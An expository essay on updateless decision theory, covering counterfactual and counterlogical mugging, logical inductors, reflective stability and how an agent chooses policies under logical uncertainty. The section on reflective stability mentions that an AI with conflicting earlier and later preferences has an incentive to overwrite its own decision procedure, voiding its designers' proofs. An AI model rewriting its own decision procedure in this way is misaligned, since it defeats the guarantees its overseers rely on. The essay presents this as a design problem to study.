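# Logical Updatelessness and the Subagent Alignment Problem

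## Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, firm or computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. In the standard account, the agent gathers evidence, revises its beliefs, and takes the action that then looks best. An updateless agent also gathers evidence, but it follows the rule that looked best before the evidence came in, even when it now knows that doing so will leave it worse off. Logical updatelessness extends this idea to evidence that comes from thinking. The agent treats the result of a finished calculation like the result of a coin toss it has just watched, and still follows the rule that looked best before it knew the result.

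Researchers have had trouble formalizing that extension satisfactorily. In 2017 Scott Garrabrant, who works on AI alignment, suggested that the trouble arises because an agent that keeps calculating also keeps getting more capable, so its early self has to direct a later self it cannot fully understand. He first called this a problem of subagent alignment, where the "subagent" is normally the agent's own successor. This diagnosis only makes sense when compared with the simpler case, in which all the evidence comes from the senses and updateless reasoning works rather well.

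### Priors, policies and expected utility

An agent's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it receives the evidence. Its utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it, given in dollars in the examples here. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For example, someone who owns an umbrella and is about to read a forecast of either rain or sun has four policies: always take the umbrella, never take it, take it only if the forecast is rain, or take it only if the forecast is sun.

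For the umbrella it makes no difference whether the person picks a policy the night before or waits for the forecast and then picks an action. The reason is arithmetical. Write $\pi$ for a policy, $o$ for an observation and $\pi(o)$ for the action that the policy assigns to it. The expected utility of the policy is then

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_{o} P(o)\; E[u \mid o, \pi(o)]$$

with one term for each observation. If each term depends only on the action at its own observation, then the policy with the best total is simply the one with the best action in every term, and an agent that waits will find the same actions one at a time. The equivalence breaks once the payoff after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after a different one. Decision theorists usually break it by adding someone who can predict the agent.

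### Newcomb's problem

The best-known decision problem involving a predictor is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A being called Omega, whose predictions are almost always right, presents an agent with two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds 1,000 dollars. The opaque box holds a million dollars if Omega predicted yesterday that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if Omega predicted that the agent would take both.

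Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what the agent should expect, given that it has taken that action. If Omega is right 99 percent of the time, taking only the opaque box yields 990,000 dollars on average and taking both yields 11,000, so the evidential agent takes only the opaque box. Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it brings about. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe the standard formal version, in which the agent draws the causes and effects as a graph, cuts the links between the action and its own causes, sets the action by hand, and sees what changes downstream. The contents of the opaque box do not change, since Omega set them yesterday. Both boxes together always hold 1,000 dollars more than the opaque box alone, so the causal agent takes both and usually gets 1,000 dollars.

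Under both theories, the agent should update on everything it has observed before comparing actions. This shared requirement matters more here than the theories' differences over what an action's consequences are.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), posted on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, describes a problem that challenges that shared step. Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, has tossed a fair coin. It tells the agent that the coin landed tails and asks for 100 dollars. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicted that the agent would hand over the 100 on tails. The agent hears of the game only after the toss, so it could not have signed a contract binding itself to pay. Nesov also specifies that the deal will never recur and that the agent did not receive the money in any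 parallel world.

| Policy | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +10,000 | −100 | +4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 4,950 dollars more on average than a policy of refusing. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses 100 dollars and gains nothing, because the reward is only on offer for heads. The causal agent refuses because paying now can't bring about the 10,000 dollars. The evidential agent also refuses, although it does well in Newcomb's problem. There, taking one box is evidence that the unopened opaque box contains the money, but here the agent has already seen tails, so paying is not evidence of any gain.

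Paying can be the better policy even if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose Omega predicts the agent correctly with probability $q$. The payer then expects $5{,}000q - 50$ dollars and the refuser expects $5{,}000(1-q)$, because Omega will sometimes reward a refuser by mistake. Paying has the higher expected value whenever $q$ exceeds 0.505, so a predictor slightly better than a coin toss is enough at these stakes.

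The same structure can arise without a superhuman being. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice draws a card that is high or low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she draws a low card, she would like to show it, since Bob will then say zero and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses a full dollar whenever she draws a high one. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob can only say one half, and she loses 25 cents every time. This policy is better on average, but when Alice draws a low card, it requires her to give up 25 cents to reduce her loss in a case that didn't happen, the one where she drew a high card.

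### Updateless decision theory

Later the same year, Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a decision procedure that pays Omega. In it, an AI's decision algorithm has source code S, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. The world is a program that calls S, or a collection of such programs if the agent is unsure which world it lives in. For each possible output, the algorithm works out how those programs would run if S returned that output on X, then returns the output with the highest expected utility. Even when X rules out a world, the algorithm does not set that world's probability to zero.

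Dai applies this procedure to counterfactual mugging, with an agent that starts with 100 dollars. If S pays when asked, the agent ends with nothing in the branch where Omega asks and 10,100 dollars in the other, an average of 5,050. If S refuses, it ends with 100 dollars in both. The difference is 4,950 dollars, which matches Nesov's figure. The agent pays because it still counts both branches after receiving the input "Omega is asking me for money".

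An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT), as the approach was later named, still uses what it sees, though the name misleads some people into thinking otherwise. Its policy is a function of observations, so it needs the observation to know which action the policy prescribes. In an example from Dai's post, balls are drawn from an urn containing five red and five white, and an algorithm must state the probability of red before each draw. A logarithmic rule scores its answers. The answers that score best on average over all possible orders of drawing are the ordinary Bayesian ones, one half at first and then four ninths if the first ball was red. The payoff for each answer here depends on that answer alone, so choosing in advance and choosing after updating give the same results, as they did with the umbrella.

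Whether an agent updates is also a separate question from whether it reasons causally or evidentially. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) places the two questions on different axes. The first axis is whether the agent conditions on its observation before choosing. The second is how it works out the consequences of a choice, which it can do causally, evidentially, or "functionally", by tracing logical as well as causal links. Every combination is a possible theory, including an updateless causal one.

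Dai's theory exists in two versions, and the difference between them matters later. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give compact formulas for both. Let $p$ be the agent's prior, $u$ its utility, $A_o$ the set of actions open to it on observing $o$, and $\pi^*$ the policy it actually follows. An agent that updates would pick the action with the highest value of $E_p[u \mid o, a]$, the expected utility given both the observation and the action. The original version, now called UDT 1.0, drops the observation from the condition:

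$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a \in A_o} E_p[\,u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\,]$$

The agent supposes only that its policy assigns $a$ to $o$, which can be true whether or not $o$ ever happens, and it takes the average over everything its prior allows. It does this separately for each observation. The revised version, UDT 1.1, compares whole policies, with $\Pi$ standing for the set of all of them:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} E_p[\,u \mid \pi^* = \pi\,]$$

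UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 agree in counterfactual mugging, where the agent makes only one decision, but they can differ when it makes several decisions that must fit together. Demski and his co-authors give an example with a red and a green button. An experimenter asks the agent to press one, erases its memory of the press, tells it that this is the second round, and asks again. Pressing green both times earns 10 dollars, pressing red both times earns 5, and a mixture earns nothing. A UDT 1.1 agent compares the four policies and presses green twice. A UDT 1.0 agent considers each press on its own and has to guess what its other self does. If it gives probability $r$ to the other self pressing red, then red is worth $5r$ and green $10(1-r)$, so it presses red whenever $r$ is above two thirds. If both selves expect red this strongly, both press red and are right about each other, but the agent earns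 5 dollars instead of 10.

Dai had assumed that optimising each action would automatically produce the best overall policy, and published UDT 1.1 after finding an apparent counterexample. *UDT1.01*, a later series of posts on making the theory computable, explains the failure in terms of game theory. The agent's selves at different observations are like teammates who share a goal but can still settle into a pattern that none of them can improve alone, even though a joint change would help everyone. UDT 1.1 removes the problem by choosing all the moves together. McAllister (2011) points out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that this calculation does not depend on any input, so the agent can do it once, remember the winning policy, and then just look up its entries.

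### Reflective stability

An agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to replace its way of deciding with another. Counterfactual mugging gives a short argument that agents who refuse to pay are unstable.

Suppose a causal or evidential agent knows about the game before the toss and can edit its own code. If it leaves its code alone, it will refuse to pay on tails, Omega will foresee the refusal, and the agent's expected gain is zero. If it rewrites itself to pay, Omega will foresee that, and the expected gain is 4,950 dollars. The causal agent accepts this reasoning because a rewrite made before the prediction is an ordinary cause of the prediction. It should be willing to pay any amount below 4,950 dollars for the edit. By its own standard of choice, then, the agent should replace that standard before the toss. An agent that would already pay doesn't need the edit.

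Nesov's agent learns of the game too late to make a contract that names it. The argument still applies if the agent expects to meet predictors of some kind, because it can make a general edit to itself in advance, so that it will do whatever it would have wanted to bind itself to do. The result of such edits depends on when the predictions happen, and is not necessarily a fully updateless agent.

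Philosophers who study plans over time might reasonably say that the refuser is consistent. A "sophisticated" planner foresees that it will refuse on tails, so it never forms the intention to pay and never breaks a plan. But it would still take the edit if someone offered it before the toss, so it is not reflectively stable.

The property matters most for artificial agents, which may be able to change their own code. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that an AI whose earlier and later choices conflict has an incentive to modify itself, and that self-modification is risky. *UDT1.01* argues that if an AI will predictably overwrite its decision procedure as soon as it can, its designers' proofs about the original procedure are wasted.

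### The case against paying

The obvious objection is that an agent who pays is knowingly throwing away 100 dollars. If the coin lands tails, the agent knows this for certain, so it also knows that paying doesn't buy a chance at anything. Nesov took this objection seriously and ended his post by asking whether giving up the money for a purely counterfactual benefit could count as winning.

The argument from self-modification does not refute the objection. It shows that an agent would do well to become a payer before the toss. An agent that never made the edit and is now asked for the money can accept this and still keep the 100 dollars. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz draws a similar distinction in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of functional decision theory, which is a close relative of UDT proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. On his view, a disposition can be profitable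 to have but irrational to act on. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Schwarz grants that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million dollars and that most who take both leave with 1,000. He still holds that taking both is the rational choice, because it guarantees the chooser 1,000 dollars more.

Defenders of paying deny that the disposition to pay can be separated from the act of paying. One commenter under *Counterfactual Mugging* imagines the coin landing heads and Omega announcing that it would have paid out 10,000 dollars if the agent had not been the refusing type. The agent would then wish it were the paying type, and being that type consists of paying when asked. The refuser will answer that wishing for a disposition is different from acting on it, so the argument tends to go in circles.

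A symmetrical variant makes a slightly stronger case for paying. Omega asks for 100 dollars whichever way the coin lands, and in each case adds 10,000 dollars if the agent would have paid on the other side. An agent that always pays is certain to gain 9,900 dollars, and one that always refuses is certain to get nothing. The refuser can no longer say that the payer did well only in a world that didn't happen. It can still say that, on either side, the payer would have been 100 dollars richer by keeping the money, which is the two-boxer's argument from Newcomb's problem. Anyone who finds that argument unconvincing there has less reason to accept it in the original mugging.

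*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* puts the updateless position more gently, as cooperating with one's past self. The recommendations stay the same, but paying looks more like keeping a promise than like following a strange theory of what actions bring about. People do keep promises even when the benefit is past and keeping them leaves them worse off.

Schwarz may still be right about what is rational on tails, but someone designing an agent doesn't have to settle that question. The designer chooses before the toss, and both sides agree on which policy earns more, judged from that point, and on which agents would want to rewrite themselves.

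Another difficulty, raised in the same comment thread, concerns the prior. Imagine a second predictor, Nomega, who asks for nothing and gives 10,000 dollars to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent will meet Nomega with probability $p$ and Omega otherwise, the paying policy is worth $4{,}950(1-p)$ and the refusing policy $10{,}000p$, so paying is better only while $p$ is below about one third. An updateless agent whose prior put more weight on Nomega than that will refuse to pay Omega, even though it can see which predictor it has met. Defenders reply that Omega is actually present and Nomega is a contrivance. That is a reason to have a sensible prior, which the agent needs because it will never correct the prior's influence on its choices as an ordinary agent would.

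### An agent that already knows all of logic

To apply the UDT 1.1 formula, an agent must calculate the expected utility of every policy before it observes anything. This requires knowing what each policy would lead to, including what Omega's prediction program would output when it examines that policy. The usual models assume that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every consequence of its beliefs and every mathematical truth relevant to its choice. It therefore knows what any such program returns, though it may not know how a coin landed.

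Choosing a policy in advance assumes a lot of the agent, which must in principle rate every possible policy. *UDT1.01* counts the policies in a simple setting where the agent receives one of two signals at each step and chooses between two actions, and finds around $10^{308}$ of them after ten steps. *Embedded Agency* says that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation it might face. An ideal Bayesian reasoner meets this condition because its prior already contains all the possibilities.

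Dai did not claim that real agents meet this standard. The 2009 post says that the agent is not logically omniscient, and gives it a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies probabilities for the consequences of each output. Dai called the handling of mathematical uncertainty an open problem and, for the time being, assumed that the agent has such a subroutine. In McAllister's formal statement, the subroutine is a function that whoever specifies the algorithm must provide at the outset, and the formalism does not describe how it might improve as the agent thinks for longer.

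A logically omniscient agent is as capable before its first observation as it will ever be, so it can write out its whole policy in advance. Its later selves only need to identify their situation and follow the policy's entry for it. They learn only empirical facts, such as that the coin landed tails or that the card is low. If Omega had decided whom to ask by computing a distant digit of pi, the agent would have known the result from the start and would have had no earlier state of ignorance from which to choose.

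## What it means not to update on a mathematical fact

Real agents start out not knowing most digits of pi, even if they know exactly how to calculate them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) compares two ways of being unsure what a computer will print when the reasoner already knows its program. In one case, the input depends on a coin toss that the reasoner didn't see, and thinking alone will never reveal how the coin landed. In the other, the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even, and the reasoner hasn't had time to work that out. The parity of that digit is a logical fact, meaning one that computation or proof alone can settle. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about such facts that comes from limited computation.

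Standard probability theory does not allow a reasoner to be uncertain about a mathematical fact. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies that the digit is a 7, as it implies every other truth of arithmetic, so a reasoner who obeys the theory must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. The agents in the usual models are therefore logically omniscient.

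### The logical coin

*Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, Nesov's follow-up to the original problem, replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. An even digit counts as tails and an odd digit as heads, with the same 10,000 dollars at stake on heads. The digit is 8, so Omega asks for the 100 dollars. A mathematical fact used as the coin is called a logical coin, and the problem is now usually called counterlogical mugging. A counterlogical is a hypothetical case in which a logical fact is different, such as this digit being odd.

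Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the digit is even. A policy of paying is worth

$$10{,}000\,(1-p) - 100\,p$$

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit has $p = 1/2$, which makes paying worth 4,950 dollars, the same as with the coin. Paying remains the better policy until $p$ passes about 0.99. An agent that has calculated the digit has $p = 1$, and for that agent paying just costs 100 dollars.

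The bet is fair only if Omega did not choose the digit with its value in mind. Otherwise Omega could look for even digits and collect 100 dollars every time. Nesov stipulates that Omega isn't trying to win and would have run the game in any case.

In *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), Vladimir Slepnev argued for paying, using an argument based on a problem of Wei Dai's. An AI has to write a program that will later face the mugging. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program will be able to, and the AI receives whatever the program earns. The AI only has to decide whether the program pays when asked, which amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins 10,000 dollars if the digit is odd and loses 100 if it is even. Any AI willing to bet on digits of pi would accept, so it would write a program that pays even after proving that the digit is even. An AI that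 expects to face the mugging itself, after more thinking, should want its later self to pay too. Reflective stability therefore seems to require a fixed "logical prior", a set of probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent keeps using to make choices after it has learned which of them are true.

Slepnev found this conclusion startling. The digit may be as obvious to the later program as 2+2=4, yet the program must still pay for the sake of a case in which arithmetic came out differently. With a real coin, a defender of paying can at least say that the coin might have landed the other way. Nesov thought this difference doesn't matter, because what matters is the agent's state of knowledge, which is the same in both cases. He also suggested treating the digit's index as the random element. If Omega picks the index by chance, about half the possible picks give an odd digit, and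 even an agent that knows every digit of pi can be unsure which one Omega will pick. That version is an ordinary counterfactual mugging. The problem is harder when everybody knows from the beginning which digit Omega will use.

### Why the agent can't just ignore the digit

An updateless agent can easily disregard the result of an ordinary coin toss. The result reaches the agent through an input, and UDT's formulas for rating policies leave that input out. A natural first attempt at handling the digit is to have the agent ignore it in the same way.

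However, the agent can learn the digit without receiving any input. To rate the policy "pay if asked", it must estimate how likely Omega is to ask, and its estimate improves as it calculates more. If it calculates for long enough, it finds the digit, $p$ goes to 1, and the expected value of paying drops from 4,950 dollars to minus 100. The agent has then updated on the digit while working out its best updateless policy. Removing its routine for computing pi would not prevent this, because a capable agent can find another way to compute pi. Forbidding all calculation would leave it unable to rate policies.

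The agent also wouldn't always want to obey the instruction. If someone offers it an even bet on the parity of the digit, its early self would want its later self to calculate the digit and bet accordingly. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* points out that an updateless policy can depend on later information. The agent therefore needs to use the digit in the bet, disregard it in the mugging, and tell the two situations apart before calculating it.

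Omega faces a similar difficulty, since it has to find out what the agent would do if the digit were different. Nesov's example uses the 10,001st digit, which is 5, and a program that pays only when the digit is odd. Because the digit is odd, Omega owes 10,000 dollars if the program would have paid on an even one. If Omega runs the program, the program calculates the true digit and pays, which doesn't show what it would do if the digit were even. Omega must instead edit the code, replacing the expression for "this digit is odd" with "false". The edited program refuses to pay, so Omega withholds the money.

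This works when the program contains one expression for the parity. Nesov concedes that the expression might be hard to find, or might not exist as a separate piece, and suggests that the meaning of the question determines which parts of the program to change. A commenter under his post objected, asking how Omega would compute a case in which 0 is odd. In the commenter's view, there is no objective answer to what a program would do if a digit of pi were different, because the answer depends on how Omega makes the edit. An agent that knew Omega's method would rewrite its own code to suit it. The commenter contrasted this with asking what the agent would do if someone told it that the digit is even. That question has a definite answer, which Omega can get by running the unedited program on that message. But an agent that checks the message against its own calculation will notice when the message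 is false.

One could try to avoid false digits by working with proofs. A comment under Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) describes a counterlogical mugging with proofs of three lengths. The agent can find short proofs, and Omega can find medium ones, which let it simulate the agent completely. Only a long proof shows whether the logical coin is true. If the coin is true, an agent that pays loses $100. If it is false, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided it finds a medium proof that "if the coin is true, the agent pays". The agent looks for short proofs of each action's payoff if the coin is true and if it is false, adds the two payoffs, and takes the action with the highest total.

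Paying provably gives a total of 9,900 dollars. Refusing could beat this only if Omega rewarded refusers too, for a total of 10,000 dollars, and that would require a medium proof that the agent pays if the coin is true. But if the agent refuses, Omega can get a medium proof of the refusal by simulating the agent. Together, the two proofs would show that the coin is false, which by assumption no medium proof can do. The agent therefore pays, because it never finds a better option.

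The commenter didn't regard this as a success, because the reasoning relies on the coin being hard, which the agent can't prove. As far as the agent can tell, there may be a medium proof that the coin is false, and then "if the coin is true, the agent pays" would be trivially provable of every agent, even one that refuses. The agent pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused. More generally, an agent too weak to find the value of a logical coin will also be too weak to prove that slightly more effort wouldn't find it. Demski answered that the agent may not need a proof, since it might guess from experience that digits of this kind are hard to predict. To do that, it needs sensible probabilities for mathematical statements before it has proofs.

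### Logical inductors

The *Logical Induction* paper supplies such probabilities by treating beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Aaronson called these assets "mathematical truth futures" in *Stuff That's Happened*. The market opens once a day, and its prices on day $n$, written $\mathbb{P}_n$, are the reasoner's beliefs after $n$ days of thinking.

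A slow "deductive process" publishes theorems. On day $n$, its list $D_n$ might contain everything that the usual axioms of arithmetic can prove in at most $n$ characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians who keep a database of machine-checked proofs. The reasoner can see the list but is meant to form good beliefs about a sentence well before it appears there.

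Traders put pressure on prices. A trader is a strategy that takes the day and the price history and produces orders to buy and sell. In an example from the paper, a trader buys four shares of "1+1=2" at 90 cents, sells three shares of "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and sells one share of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unproved claim about prime numbers, at 98 cents. The net cost is 2.47 dollars. Once the list contains "1+1=2", the four shares are worth 4 dollars and the three shares of "1+1≠2" are worth nothing. The trader owes a dollar on Goldbach's conjecture if it is true, so its profit is 53 cents in that case and 1.53 dollars if the conjecture is false.

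Traders must also respond smoothly to prices. Otherwise, a sentence that refers to its own price could make the market fail. For example, if a sentence is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, everyone should buy it below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, so no price is right. If a trader responds smoothly, buying at some prices and selling at others, there must be a price at which it does neither, and the market can use that price.

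What the market has to avoid is exploitation. Write $T_i$ for a trader's orders on day $i$, and let a "world" $\mathbb{W}$ be any assignment of true and false to all sentences that agrees with the theorems in $D_n$ and with the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not". The trader's possible net worths are the numbers

$$\left\{\, \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i \le n} T_i\Big) \;:\; n \ge 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ agrees with } D_n \right\}.$$

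A trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, meaning the trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share every day. Until the theorem appears on the list, the trader's possible losses grow by 50 cents a day. After that, the possible losses stop growing and the trader earns 50 cents a day forever.

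A logical inductor is a market that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if the time it takes to choose its orders grows no faster than some power of $n$. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter companion paper, notes that this definition of efficiency isn't crucial. Other definitions would give better or worse inductors.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. They start from the fact that for any one trader there are prices at which it won't trade. Then they merge the traders into a single "supertrader", which accounts for more of them every day, and set each day's prices so that it can't trade profitably.

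The traders make the prices behave well. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between two levels, a trader could buy low and sell high indefinitely, so every price must converge. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability and every theorem costs one dollar. More usefully, prices come to reflect patterns long before anyone can check them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The statement that it does so on input $n$ is easy to write down but may take ages to verify. If the market kept underpricing such statements, a trader could profit by buying them and waiting for the proofs, so from some point on the market gives the $n$th statement a high price by day $n$.

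When no efficient trader can find a pattern, the market learns the frequencies. If late digits of pi are hard to predict, it learns to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents and "this digit is even" at about 50. With more running time, the price of any particular digit's parity moves to zero or a dollar. The earlier prices give an exact meaning to the state of ignorance that counterlogical mugging requires. The algorithm is not a practical reasoner, as "Logical Induction" acknowledges. It wastes resources, its guarantees hold only in the long run, which may be extremely long, and it has no way of choosing what to think about.

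### No prior to go back to

With logical inductors available, one might expect updateless decision theory to carry over to mathematics. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, explained why it doesn't, using a game with a hidden bit $b$. The agent knows the bit and chooses to take 5 or 10. A predictor, more powerful than the agent in every other way, does not know the bit and gives each value probability one half. Apart from a constant scale factor, the agent's payoff is

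$$A + 100\, b\; Q(A = 5 \mid b = 0),$$

where $A$ is what the agent takes and $Q$ is the predictor's probability. When $b$ is 1, then, the agent gets a large bonus if the predictor expects that it would have taken 5 on a 0. The best policy is to take 5 on a 0 and 10 on a 1, which yields 5 in half the cases and 110 in the other half, for an average of 57.5. An agent that knows the bit and uses a logical inductor to compare its actions learns almost always to take 10, and averages about 10. On a 0 the prediction has no effect on its payoff, and on a 1 it can't change what it would have done on a 0.

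Garrabrant regards such situations as common. People who might one day have a secret benefit from behaving the same way whether or not they have one, even if this does them some social harm. Poker players constantly accept small losses with one hand to protect what they could do with another.

An ordinary Bayesian agent would solve the game by using its prior to choose its policy, since its later beliefs are that prior conditioned on what it has observed. A logical inductor's prices on day 1,000 come from a thousand days of trading, by strategies that were not yet in the market on day 1, rather than from conditioning its day 1 prices on a thousand days of theorems. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes choosing a policy with the early prices, which are still available but are only a crude first guess.

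Garrabrant had tried to fix this with a universal inductor. Roughly, this is a logical inductor that is never given any theorems and whose prices form a proper probability distribution at every stage. The distribution is over infinite strings of bits, where each bit gives the truth value of one sentence. When conditioned on the axioms of arithmetic, a universal inductor behaves like a logical inductor for arithmetic. So it looks like the missing prior, in which learning a theorem is just conditioning on one more observation.

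The proposed agent had two parts. One generated a list of logical facts. The other chose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each possible list of facts. It used the universal inductor to rate every policy and chose the best one before looking at the actual list. Formally, this is UDT with theorems in place of sensory observations.

This approach fails on counterlogical mugging because the agent needs to give real weight to the case in which the distant digit of pi is different, and a powerful universal inductor gives that case almost none. Universal inductors assign higher probability to strings with short descriptions, and pi has one, since a few lines of code can print its digits forever. A string that follows pi for a trillion places and then departs from it takes longer to describe, because the description must also specify where and how it departs. After seeing enough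 early digits of pi, the inductor therefore assigns high probability to the rest of pi, including the distant digit, even without the axioms of arithmetic or any theorems.

Garrabrant concluded that a universal inductor is uncertain about the wrong thing. It doesn't know which mathematical theory describes its world, but it lacks the relevant kind of uncertainty about what computations will output. An agent can be undecided about axioms and still have no doubt about the trillionth digit of pi. He came to see updatelessness about the choice of theory, and much of the earlier research on probabilities over complete theories, as mostly a distraction. One commenter defended that research, arguing that an uncomputable question can be a useful stand-in for a computable one that takes too long to answer.

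The lesson seems right. The trillionth digit of pi is simple to describe but slow to compute. A prior based only on description length will treat the digit as known, but an agent about to be mugged over it needs a prior that also reflects how long the calculation takes.

### Whether a false digit describes any world

In 2018 Alex Appel, who later wrote the *UDT1.01* posts, used universal inductors to question the goal itself. Omega bases a mugging on a distant binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for 1 dollar. If the digit is 1, Omega gives the agent 2 dollars, provided the agent would have paid on a 0. If the agent gives probability $q$ to the digit being 1, the policy of paying is worth $2q - (1-q) = 3q - 1$ dollars, so the agent adopts it whenever $q$ is above one third. At even odds, the policy is worth 50 cents.

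Suppose the agent takes its probabilities from a universal inductor that has run long enough to know the digit. If the digit is 1, $q$ is close to 1, and the agent commits to paying on a 0, which it is sure it will never see. If the digit is 0, $q$ is close to 0, and the agent refuses to pay. The agent therefore never pays but collects 2 dollars whenever there is a reward, so it does better than an honest payer. In effect, it plans to calculate the digit and to treat any conflicting report as evidence that it is inside Omega's hypothetical.

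Appel argued that it is far harder than it sounds to make the agent's calculation also come out differently in the hypothetical, which is the natural way to keep the agent from noticing anything. An inductor's traders include some that compute pi by textbook methods, some that use undiscovered methods, some that work on encrypted data, some that estimate digits by random sampling, and some that check themselves and report an error if anything has changed. To fool all of them, Omega must falsify the digit, everything connected with it, everything connected with that, and so on until little of mathematics remains. Appel compared this to asking what an algorithm that uses a standard way of factoring matrices would output if that way of factoring did not exist. That question has no sensible answer, and Appel held that there is no clean counterlogical for the digit either.

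Omega could instead alter only the calculations of pi that it can find. Appel gives an example with two inductors that give the same answers in ordinary use. Most of the wealth in inductor A belongs to traders whose calculations Omega fails to recognise, while most of the wealth in inductor B belongs to traders whose calculations Omega can alter. Suppose the digit is really 1 and Omega simulates what each inductor's agent would do if it were 0. In the simulation, inductor A still believes the digit is 1, so its agent follows the commitment described above and pays. Inductor B believes the digit is 0, so its agent refuses. In the real world, A's agent therefore receives the money and B's gets nothing. The two agents would behave identically outside the simulation, but Omega treats them differently because of how they compute. Appel considered this test unfair because no way of deciding can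 do well against an Omega that rewards hidden features of an agent's computation. Counterlogical mugging would then be mainly a problem about influencing the predictor's calculation and would have little to do with caring about impossible worlds.

Garrabrant's hidden-bit game avoids the issue by assuming that the predictor has accurate beliefs about what the agent would do if given a false bit. The bits are sentences that the axioms of arithmetic leave open, so changing one does not affect the rest of mathematics, whereas changing a digit of pi would.

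Two replies to Appel limit what the argument establishes. One reader objected that counterlogical mugging is about questions the agent can't answer in advance, so an inductor that already knows the digit no longer faces that problem. Another described a mugging in which Omega never simulates a false world. Before anyone can compute anything about the parity of a certain digit, Omega estimates how likely the agent is to pay 1 dollar later, given that the digit is odd. Later, when everyone can compute the parity, Omega gives the agent 10 dollars with that probability if the digit is even. If the digit is odd, the agent can choose whether to pay the dollar. At even odds, an agent that reliably pays expects 4.50 dollars, and one that reliably refuses expects nothing.

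This game has the structure of counterfactual mugging, because an agent that has found the digit to be odd gains nothing by paying. But Omega needs only an ordinary conditional probability, formed before it knows whether the digit is odd or even, and a logical inductor could supply that. Appel's argument is therefore convincing against any Omega that has to edit the agent's mind, but much weaker against one that makes its prediction before it knows the parity. The agent here still needs its own belief from before it knew the parity to judge the bet.

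### Two types of updatelessness

Demski's post, written around the same time, helps locate the trouble by distinguishing "all-upside" from "mixed-upside" cases. In an all-upside case, choosing from an earlier point of view makes the agent better off in its actual situation. In a mixed-upside case, the agent gives something up in its actual situation to benefit possible selves that it no longer believes in.

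Demski's example of an all-upside case is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor is weaker than the agent. The agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor has predicted, so it regards the contents of the opaque box as settled and takes both boxes. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can foresee by simple reasoning that such an agent will take both, so it leaves the opaque box empty and the agent gets 1,000 dollars. If an agent instead disregards its extra power and takes only the opaque box, the predictor can foresee that just as easily, and the agent gets a million dollars. The agent loses nothing by disregarding its extra power, and doing so is the better policy under any prior over digits or coins.

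Counterfactual mugging is the standard mixed-upside case. The agent that pays is in the losing branch, and how good the policy looks depends entirely on the probabilities the agent uses to judge it. One commenter thought that in both all-upside and mixed-upside problems the gain goes to a different possible self, and that the real difference is whether the self making the choice would still exist if it chose otherwise. Demski largely agreed. He added that a commitment in an all-upside case rules out possibilities in a way that is certainly an improvement, while in a mixed-upside case it is a gamble. Under logical uncertainty, it is unclear which prior to use to judge a gamble, so policies that are good whatever the odds are easier to justify.

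Appel's objection does not defeat all-upside updatelessness. Agent Simulates Predictor does not require an account of what would have happened if pi had been different. The predictor predicts the agent's real behaviour with a real calculation and pays in the real world. The agent only has to keep its choice from depending on its simulation of the predictor. Counterlogical mugging, by contrast, requires both a weight for a false mathematical statement and an account of how the agent would have acted if that statement were true. The early-estimate version still requires the weight but not the account.

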